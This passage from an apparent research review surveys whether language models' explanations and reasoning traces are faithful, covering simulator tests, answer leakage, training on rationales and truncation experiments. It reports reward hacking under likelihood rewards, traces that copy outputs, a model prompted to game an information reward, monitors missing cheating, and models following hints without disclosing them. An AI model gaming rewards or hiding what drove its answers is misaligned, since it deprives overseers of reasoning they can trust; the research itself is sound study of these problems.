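In every family, a model's own explanations helped simulators predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, and none of the differences is plausibly due to chance. One example shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. The new case gave her more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted the answer correctly when given the model's own explanation,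 but not when given the other model's.

The paper concludes that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models do not write a hidden reasoning trace, so their advantage cannot come from rereading one. But the advantage does not have to come from introspection. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignation may mention that association in an explanation and rely on it in a prediction without observing its own computation.

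The same table shows that 88% to 95% of the gain remained after the replacement. Different models may use similar criteria, so another model's explanation could fairly describe both. The gain could also come from general information about the task, or from making the first answer sound firm. In any of these cases, a high NSG does not show that a model has described anything specific to itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for privileged knowledge in another way and found no evidence of it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one version, each model trained on data about itself, and in another, on data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

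The two results are compatible. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the replacement explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had not learned from the other model's behaviour. In the work of Karvonen and colleagues, the outside model had learned from many examples of the other model's behaviour. A model's explanation may therefore contain information about that model that another model lacks at first but could learn from such examples.

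### People as simulators

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes a human study in which 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions based on StrategyQA. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely. Each of the other four changed the original question in a specific way, such as replacing a word with a close synonym, turning "all" into "some" or adding a relevant fact. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

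With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be chance. The equivalent NSG is about 5%. Their confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the follow-up question also depended on, but were little use when the question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some were persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one participant read that mail carriers had less dangerous jobs than some other workers, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

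Language models gained much more from explanations in the same paper. Explanations improved the average accuracy of a weaker simulator by 30 to 32 points and that of a stronger one by 15 to 16. The scoring may account for some of this. The simulators could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one was only 40.5% accurate on one type of yes-or-no question. This is below chance, probably because refusals counted as errors. An explanation could then raise the score just by getting the simulator to guess. Human and machine predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, so the machine results are a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

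The tasks also help explain why people gained less than the simulators in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Records of employees or patients share the same few features, so a reason such as "short time at the company" applies directly to the next case, but a fact about one StrategyQA question may have no bearing on a reworded version. NSG was low even with language models as simulators when cases depended on social or moral judgements. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, it was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

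### Explanations built from feature attributions

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own explanations with ones built from feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. To compute the attributions, they altered parts of a passage and recorded how the model's answer changed. They then used a template to turn the most influential sentence or word into an explanation.

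They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. GPT-5-mini had to predict the exact answers of three small models. The table gives the lowest and highest gains across the three:

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
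| most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording did not help, and a plain template that quoted a whole sentence did better than most explanations in the models' own words. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task.

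Their example shows how an explanation can leak the answer to a new question when both questions are about the same passage. The new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The model's reasoning about the earlier question already included this fact. After reading it, the simulator changed its prediction from 1890 to "no answer", which matched the model's reply.

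This may be why step-by-step reasoning did better in this study than in others. Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage for it, and neither did the study with human participants. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users were more helpful than their reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. The new inputs in that paper described different people, so a detailed discussion of the first case could not contain the answer to the next one.

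### From prediction to reasoning

A false explanation can predict behaviour well. Suppose a harbour master cancels sailings when the waves are high but tells passengers that the wind is too strong. Strong wind usually raises the waves, so passengers who believe this will predict most cancellations correctly. They will be wrong on days when the waves are high but the wind is light. A test that draws its new inputs from real data may include few such days, because it keeps features together that usually occur together. Artificial inputs can separate those features but may describe impossible cases.

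In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model's explanations to match its behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handled types of request, such as questions about its identity or emotions, and rewarded descriptions that agreed with its responses. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81 after training. Because the reward depended only on whether the description matched the response, Llama could have learned to report what guided its refusals or merely to summarize their pattern, and NSG would be the same in both cases.

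Agreement alone was also too easy to achieve. Pres and colleagues found that descriptions often collapsed into the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response and gives little idea of what the model will refuse. They had to ask for specific conditions and adjust the training to prevent this.

Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence of a cause. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generates random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The names therefore contributed to the error. The experiment does not identify the computation by which they did so, and Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about what happens inside the model.

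They also gave simulators three tools that read a model's internal activations, including the kind that Šekrst and Geld criticize. None improved predictions about the effects of such edits. The tools usually described both the feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. For edits that changed behaviour, descriptions from the tool that Šekrst and Geld discuss included a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

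A true explanation can also fail to help. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This may be how it reached its answer. But to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Without that knowledge, the simulator may predict wrongly even if the explanation is true.

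Some accurate explanations imply that prediction is impossible. In another driving dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, no simulator could have reliably predicted its next choice. Testing the explanation would require giving GPT-5.2 the same dilemma many times to see whether its choices varied.

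## Training experiments with leaky explanations

Simulators still see an explanation when they predict answers to new questions. In a stricter test, a student, usually another model, learns from examples with explanations and then answers new examples without them. A leaked answer to a training example doesn't help with a different example, so explanations can raise the student's score only through what it has learned from them.

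### Students tested without explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions to predict future ones. Comments on what the committee valued would help with this. A comment like "We received far too many applications" reveals that an application was rejected, but it wouldn't help the applicant predict other decisions.

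In their experiments, one student learns from inputs and a teacher model's predictions, and another also learns from explanations of those predictions. Both then predict from new inputs alone:

value of explanations = accuracy after training with them − accuracy after training without them

Accuracy here means how often a student agreed with the teacher, not with the gold label. The teacher was a sentiment classifier for film reviews, and each explanation highlighted 10% of a review's words. Some students learned to direct their attention to the highlighted words ("attention regularization"), while others learned to predict the highlights as well as the label ("multitask learning").

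The researchers also designed "trivial" explanations that leaked the label. These highlighted the first 10% of the words in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one, so a student that saw them at test time could have inferred every label from the position of the highlights. The table shows the accuracy of three students tested without the highlights. BERT is a pretrained language model, and BiLSTM is an older kind of network.

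| Highlights in training | BERT, attention, 1,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.5% | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| random words | 90.6% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| trivial code | 82.8% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| words the teacher attended to most | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not beat the control without explanations. This is true of both BERT students in the table but not of the BiLSTM, which gained 6.3 points from trivial explanations. It also gained 4.7 points from random highlights, so most of the gain evidently came from having a second task to learn. With 8,000 reviews, random highlights did better than trivial explanations.

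The fall to 82.8% also overstates how uninformative the trivial code is, because attention regularization pushed that student to focus on the opening of each review, which is worse than no guidance.

With 600 reviews, highlights chosen by people raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The benefit shrank as the researchers replaced more of the highlighting with noise, so the test responds to the content of the highlights. The gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the teacher was right about 93.5% of reviews. Highlighting words that usually express sentiment would help a student agree with that teacher even if the teacher had relied on something else.

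People learned less than models did. Thirty crowd workers studied 40 reviews with highlighted words, then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 reviews without highlights. Their accuracy was 69% when the highlights were the words the teacher attended to and 75% when they were random words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Models have had difficulty learning from free-text explanations that are available only during training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the student models that gained from training still had explanations at test time. When Hase and colleagues used human explanations only as additional training material, accuracy did not improve significantly. They suggest that models may learn from the labels leaked in human explanations at the expense of the other content.

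### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers often train a model on reasoning traces that reached the correct answer. If the model cannot solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the answer and ask for a trace that arrives there. Lee and colleagues tested this remedy by training two copies of Qwen3-8B on their correct traces for 935 mathematics problems, one on the traces written blind and the other on those written with the answer visible. The two students then solved new problems:

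| Test | Trained on blind traces | Trained on answer-visible traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the blind traces left it about as good as before, while training on the answer-visible traces made it much worse. The blind traces were longer, but training on them still gave 95.0% when they were cut to the length of the answer-visible ones.

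Lee and colleagues call a trace "answer-first" if it states the final answer within the first 20% of its length. The students' own traces on MATH-500, written without any answer in view, had these answer-first rates:

| Model | All problems | The 387 problems that all three models solved |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 38.7% | 37.1% |
| trained on blind traces | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| trained on answer-visible traces | 48.7% | 45.2% |

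The second column removes differences caused only by one student failing more often. The student trained on answer-visible traces had learned to answer early, but it also wrote longer traces, so the first 20% of its traces contained more text. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead of a percentage, the gap on the solved problems shrank from 9.4 points to between 2.3 and 4.4.

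Their explanation is that a writer who knows the answer can argue towards it, whereas a solver has to search for it. A student that imitates the writer learns to name an answer early and defend it, but at test time that early answer is only a guess. Consistent with this, 74.2% of the student's incorrect traces were answer-first, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones. It also gave no answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

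An intervention on the traces supports this account. A student trained only on the 438 answer-visible traces that stated the answer early scored 64.2% on MATH-500, while a student trained on blind traces for the same problems scored 94.0%. The researchers then deleted the line in which each of the 438 traces first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, so the early statement caused most of the drop in score.

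Showing the model the answer did less harm than telling it to reason towards that answer. When the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. With two instructions that were more neutral, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, and the researchers found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

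A reader with the complete traces could find the correct answer in either set. A score based on predicting that answer would therefore not have reflected the difference between the sets, which lowered the student's performance by 16 points.

### Sound explanations that make poor training targets

An explanation can leak the label and be medically sound, yet still be poor training data for a model. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. A language model wrote the training explanations after seeing each record and its correct label. A clinical expert judged a sample of them to be accurate and true to the records.

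The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops dementia than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Across a large set of training configurations, models that learned to output only the label averaged 0.734, and models that learned to write an explanation first averaged 0.604. Reversing the order, with the same explanations, removed the loss:

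| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues point out that in training, the label follows an explanation whose writer knew the label, while in use it follows the model's own explanation, which may be wrong. Leakage would make this mismatch worse. One training explanation ends with the statement that the record supports progression to a diagnosis within five years. A model can predict the label from that sentence, so it has little need to learn what in the record distinguishes people who will be diagnosed from everyone else.

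But the writer always saw the label, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of leakage from the effect of explaining first. Explaining first can lower accuracy by itself. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 had up to ten attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only explanations that reached the correct answer. Training LLaMA-2-7B on them raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. A student's lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the explanations leaked the answer. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is stronger evidence because both of their students learned to reason before answering.

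### A game that rewards helpful explanations

Instead of imitating finished explanations, a model can learn by trial and error which explanations earn a reward. Hase and colleagues set this up as a game between a task model, which answers and explains, and a simulator. Both do well when the simulator succeeds, so the easiest strategy is for the explanation to state the answer. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for leakage:

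reward = α × p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) × p(ŷ | e)

The first probability is the one the simulator assigns to the model's answer ŷ given both the question x and the explanation e. The second is the probability it assigns to ŷ given only the explanation. The weight α sets the balance between them.

If α is 0.5, a bare restatement of the answer gets a reward of 0, because it makes the simulator certain with or without the question. A reason that makes the simulator 90% sure with the question but only 50% sure without it gets 0.2. If α rises to 0.9, the restatement gets 0.80 and the reason 0.76, so leaking again gets the higher reward. A sound argument that gives away its conclusion always gets the same reward as the restatement.

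The game reduced leakage but did not clearly improve the explanations. For the joint model that explained its own answer on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Its LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, though not significantly, and the simulator's accuracy fell from 92.31% to 87.68%.

Only one of the four changes in LAS under this training method was significant, a rise on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08 for the joint model that explained from the question alone. Even this gain is uncertain, because that model's score had varied widely between training runs without the game. A second training method, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable, and on both datasets it lowered the LAS of the model that explained its own answer.

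### Rewarding the likelihood of the correct answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a trace if the final answer passes an automatic check. Many questions have a reference answer but no reliable checker, since a correct reply can take many forms. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore reward a trace r for a question q according to how likely it makes the reference answer a. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability P(a | q, r). *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, so that long answers do not all score near zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards with log P(a | q, r).

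The logarithmic reward is almost the same as informativeness. The information a trace r gives about an answer a to a question q is log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q). Training compares traces on the same question, for which the second term is constant, so it favours the traces that are most informative to the model itself.

Stating the answer in the trace can therefore be an optimal strategy. If the correct answer is 7, a trace that says only "The answer is 7" makes 7 almost certain to come next and gets nearly the maximum reward, so a full derivation cannot score noticeably higher. Hiding the reference answer from the model while it writes the trace protects these methods, because the model can then leak only an answer it has already guessed or worked out.

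The form of the reward affects whether guessing pays. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and is right to be 60% sure. It can write a trace that leaves its confidence at 60%, or one that declares "yes" and raises it to 99%:

| Trace | Average reward, probability | Average reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the question open | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| declares "yes" | 0.60 | −1.85 |

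The probability favours declaring the best guess without giving any reason. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily, so it favours leaving the question open.

The logarithmic reward often removed the reasoning instead of filling it with leaked answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that traces became shorter early in training in every setting they tried. Their length later recovered on mathematics problems with short answers, but traces stayed very short on problems with long answers, such as proofs. There, the models did about as well as models that learned the reference answers without any reasoning. Rewarding length preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. Traces may shorten because this kind of training also teaches the model directly to produce the reference answer after whatever trace it has written, so the answer can become more likely without any help from the trace.

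Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, use the correct answer more closely. They replace the model's final answer with the reference answer and reward the preceding trace for making it likely. They also show the model the reference answer and check which words of the trace then become more probable. Those words get more credit. This resembles the answer-visible writing that harmed the students of Lee and colleagues, but accuracy rose:

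| Training | Mathematics and science | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.76% | 31.21% |
| reward for a correct final answer | 31.48% | 34.56% |
| reward for the likelihood of the reference answer | 31.49% | 36.37% |
| the same, with credit for individual words | 33.97% | 37.04% |

The difference may be that the model still wrote every trace without seeing the reference answer. That answer affected only how strongly training reinforced each word, and a limit prevented it from turning a penalty into a reward. Higher accuracy shows that the traces helped the model reach correct answers, but not whether they state those answers too early.

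### Penalizing predictability

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, faced a more direct risk of leakage. They trained a refiner model to rewrite questions so that other models could solve them more easily. The refiner earned a reward when a solver got the right answer, so it could earn the reward by including the answer in the rewritten question.

The penalty uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A separate judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer after the original question and again after the rewritten one. If perplexity falls by more than a set factor, the refiner loses part of its reward. For a single-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the answer's probability, so if rewriting the question raises that probability from 10% to 50%, perplexity falls from 10 to 2, a factor of five.

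This penalizes almost exactly what the likelihood methods reward, because a rewrite should make the question clearer without solving it, whereas a reasoning trace is supposed to solve it. Applying the same penalty to a trace would punish valid reasoning whenever it settled the answer. The penalty also allows some leakage, because it doesn't apply to rewrites that raise the answer's probability by less than the threshold.

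### When the model chooses what to predict

A model rewarded for making its own output predictable can also earn the reward by changing that output, which it can't do when the reference answer is fixed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an extreme example from training that didn't involve explanations. When researchers gave responses that met the instructions an additional reward for being likely, the average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the text became highly repetitive, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

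Anwar and colleagues, who use mutual information between trace and output as a reward, acknowledge that the trace could just copy the output. The way they estimate mutual information makes this harder. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces with their outputs. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all 16. If every trace leads to the same answer, stating that answer adds no reward, because the other traces predict it equally well. Copying is rewarded when the outputs differ and each trace contains its own output.

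To check for copying, they counted how often a trace contained the complete final output word for word. They compared models trained with the information reward, alongside two others, with models trained only on true success at the task:

| Task | Trained on true success | Trained with the information reward |
|---|---|---|
| writing Python programs | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| solving mathematics problems | 83.73% | 76.11% |
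| translating mathematical statements into Lean | 0.00% | 52.96% |

Mathematical derivations normally state the answer before repeating it as the final output, so the high rates in the second row are unsurprising. The increase is in the third row, where the output is a statement in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Anwar and colleagues attribute the increase to drafting, since the copied statement typically starts more than halfway through the trace. But the model corrected itself in only 4.76% of these traces, so it apparently didn't revise most of the drafts.

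They also deleted the copied passages and had a monitor judge from the remaining text whether the model was cheating. The monitor's accuracy barely changed on any task. On the Lean task, however, its accuracy was only about 51% before the deletion. Roughly a quarter of the outputs were cheats, so a monitor that always answered "not cheating" would have been right about 74% of the time. The monitor was making so little use of the copied passages that deleting them could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

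In a further test, Anwar and colleagues told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, about the reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its traces on science questions contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they described the estimate and how to exploit it. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces under either of these prompts, and the estimated information did not rise much. They conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward. However, the judge looked for signs of intent, so it could miss cases where the model repeated its answer without stating why.

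It is also unclear how much of the repetition came from training. With an ordinary task reward, the prompt that described the estimate produced repeated answers in 2.0% of traces, which suggests that the information reward contributed. The researchers did not run that comparison for the prompt that produced repeated answers in 55.1% of traces.

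## Experiments on the reasoning traces of language models

A language model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace can help to produce the answer. Leakage therefore means something different here than it does for crowd workers, who explain a known answer and have no need to state it. A worked solution normally ends with its answer, so someone who reads the whole trace can predict the final answer almost perfectly, whether the trace is a derivation or a guess followed by padding. That accuracy leaves open whether the earlier steps helped to produce the answer.

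Researchers experiment on a language model's reasoning trace by cutting it short, altering a step, or passing part of it to another model, and then checking which answer results.

Much of this work goes back to two papers from 2023. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts containing text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. The experiment did not show which of the written steps the models had used. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the steps themselves.

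### Cutting a trace short

Lanham and colleagues had a model with 175 billion parameters reason about multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They then cut each trace after every sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four did not change it. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The scores below are roughly the average share of cut or corrupted traces that led to a different answer:

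| Dataset | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. But relying more on reasoning did not consistently make the model more accurate, so steps can influence an answer without being good. On LogiQA the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag the model did better without reasoning.

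Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace might help regardless of its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a trace, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing, at least in the model tested.

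Newer models write far longer traces. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced three Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence. Averaged over all the tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to pick a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

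An interrupted model is in an unusual position, though, and its forced answers are noisy. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues saw and smoothed out about three brief flips per trace, where the answer changed and then reverted within a few sentences. A constant answer can also hide a rise in the model's confidence.

### Altering a step

In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. It had evidently used the altered figure, even though the question still gave 24%.

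A single alteration can miss a step that matters. If a trace makes the same calculation twice, corrupting either copy may change nothing, because the model can read the other. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small numerical errors in all of them. Each time, they compare the model's confidence in its original answer when the step is intact with its confidence when the step contains an error:

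score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps corrupted|)

Suppose a step repeats an earlier calculation. Corrupting the step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 70% to 30% when they are corrupted too. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, so it also reflects the effect the step could have without the earlier ones.

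Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that corrupting it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Decorative and influential steps alternated within the same trace, so a reader can't separate them by discarding the second half.

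Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The score therefore reflects something about what the model needs in order to answer, but a high-scoring step isn't necessarily reasoning. The sentence "The answer is 7" could score very highly, because a model that reads "The answer is 8" instead may well copy the 8.

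### A step can be true and unused

Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning may be faithful even if it is produced after the conclusion is settled, and that reasoning produced earlier may still be unfaithful. They avoid calling every unused step unfaithful.

Deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace tests whether the model needed to read its own words, not whether those words describe its computation. Suppose a model reads a weather report and works out, before writing anything, that the ferry will sail because the wind is light. It then writes that down. Deleting the sentence doesn't change the answer, because the model can work it out again from the report, but the sentence is still a true account of how the model reached the answer.

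The same doubt applies to tests based on hints. A model may follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it and still use the reasoning it wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes traces that a hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful on this second test. The paper argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right if "faithful" means that the model used what it wrote, but a reader who wants to know everything that influenced the answer still wouldn't learn about the hint.

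The text of a trace is also an unreliable guide to how its steps depend on each other. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces as networks of premises, conclusions, checks and corrections. The causal links it measured between steps did not follow the links in the text. Even when a step begins with "therefore", the model may have taken the conclusion from somewhere other than the preceding steps.

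### Passing part of a trace to another model

A model given its own reasoning trace may be able to answer correctly without it. Giving the trace to a weaker model reduces that problem. *Reasoning that Travels* gave traces written by three stronger models ("providers") to four weaker ones ("receivers"), which tried to solve the same problems. It divided each trace into ten parts and revealed them cumulatively. At each stage, the receiver either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first.

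On the AIME competition problems, whose answers are whole numbers, the receivers solved 16% to 46% by themselves, while the providers solved 70% to 84%. With complete traces, the receivers came within 0.2 points of the providers on average. This improvement doesn't establish that reasoning passed from one model to another, because a receiver that merely copied the last line of the trace would have done just as well.

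So the researchers located the point where each trace first gave away the answer. For AIME, they searched for the correct number standing alone in the text. Answers to MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions that need specialist knowledge) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose solution is a grid of facts) can't be found by matching a string, so there they used a language model as a judge. Its verdict matched a manual check in all 50 cases inspected from each dataset. They then asked whether receivers first got the answer right before or after that point:

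| Dataset | Before the answer appeared, answering at once | Before the answer appeared, after further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not given |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

These figures are shares of first successes, not gains in accuracy. On AIME, receivers that had to answer at once almost never succeeded until the part of the trace they saw contained the correct number. All four improved at nearly the same rate, as expected if they were copying the same number. On MMLU-Pro they often succeeded earlier, but their success rates already differed before they saw any of the trace. Much of that early success therefore came from what they already knew.

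ZebraLogic falls in between because a trace can reveal its answer piece by piece. By the time they first succeeded, receivers that answered immediately had typically seen 83% of the correct grid, while those that could continue reasoning had seen only 38%. A search for the complete answer would have missed most of the leakage in the first group.

The second column is the better evidence that unfinished reasoning has value, since the receivers had to supply the rest themselves. But its results need some discounting, because a receiver had up to ten attempts per problem, one for each part revealed, and could have solved some problems unaided. The researchers therefore looked separately at 494 AIME cases in which the receiver had failed without help and succeeded before the answer appeared. In 47.6% of these cases, the partial trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up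 the equations. In 47.4%, it supplied concrete intermediate results, and the rest were unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and people agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

The search for the number on AIME has its own bias, because an answer such as 12 may appear early as an intermediate value and make the leak seem to occur too soon. That would overstate how many immediate answers came after the leak, but it would also make the 88.1% an underestimate.

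To limit leakage, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, had a language model delete any declared answer from a trace before passing it on. They then measured how often five models agreed with one another. On medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% without reasoning to as much as 66% with a shared trace. Some leakage probably remained, because deleting the declared answer may leave a calculation complete except for its last line.

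The models converged on wrong answers as well as right ones, so more agreement did not mean better answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning, but only 24% when it received traces from a much smaller model. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made one small model's traces far more persuasive to other models, whose agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.39 while their accuracy stayed at about 0.30. Fifteen researchers who rated the medical traces tended to prefer those that produced more agreement, though the comparison covered only four kinds of trace.

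### Does early commitment mean an easy question?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that when an answer settles in the first tenth of a trace, it is in many cases because the question was easy. An early answer therefore doesn't by itself mean that the rest of the trace is for show. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer, training a small classifier (a probe) on the model's internal activations, and having another language model read the text so far.

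On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS's traces lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

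On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But on a question about Python, the model first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2, then noted that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

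How easy a question is depends on the model. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on an answer later for the same MMLU questions. Lanham and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that larger models relied less on their written reasoning for most tasks, presumably because they could do the tasks without it.

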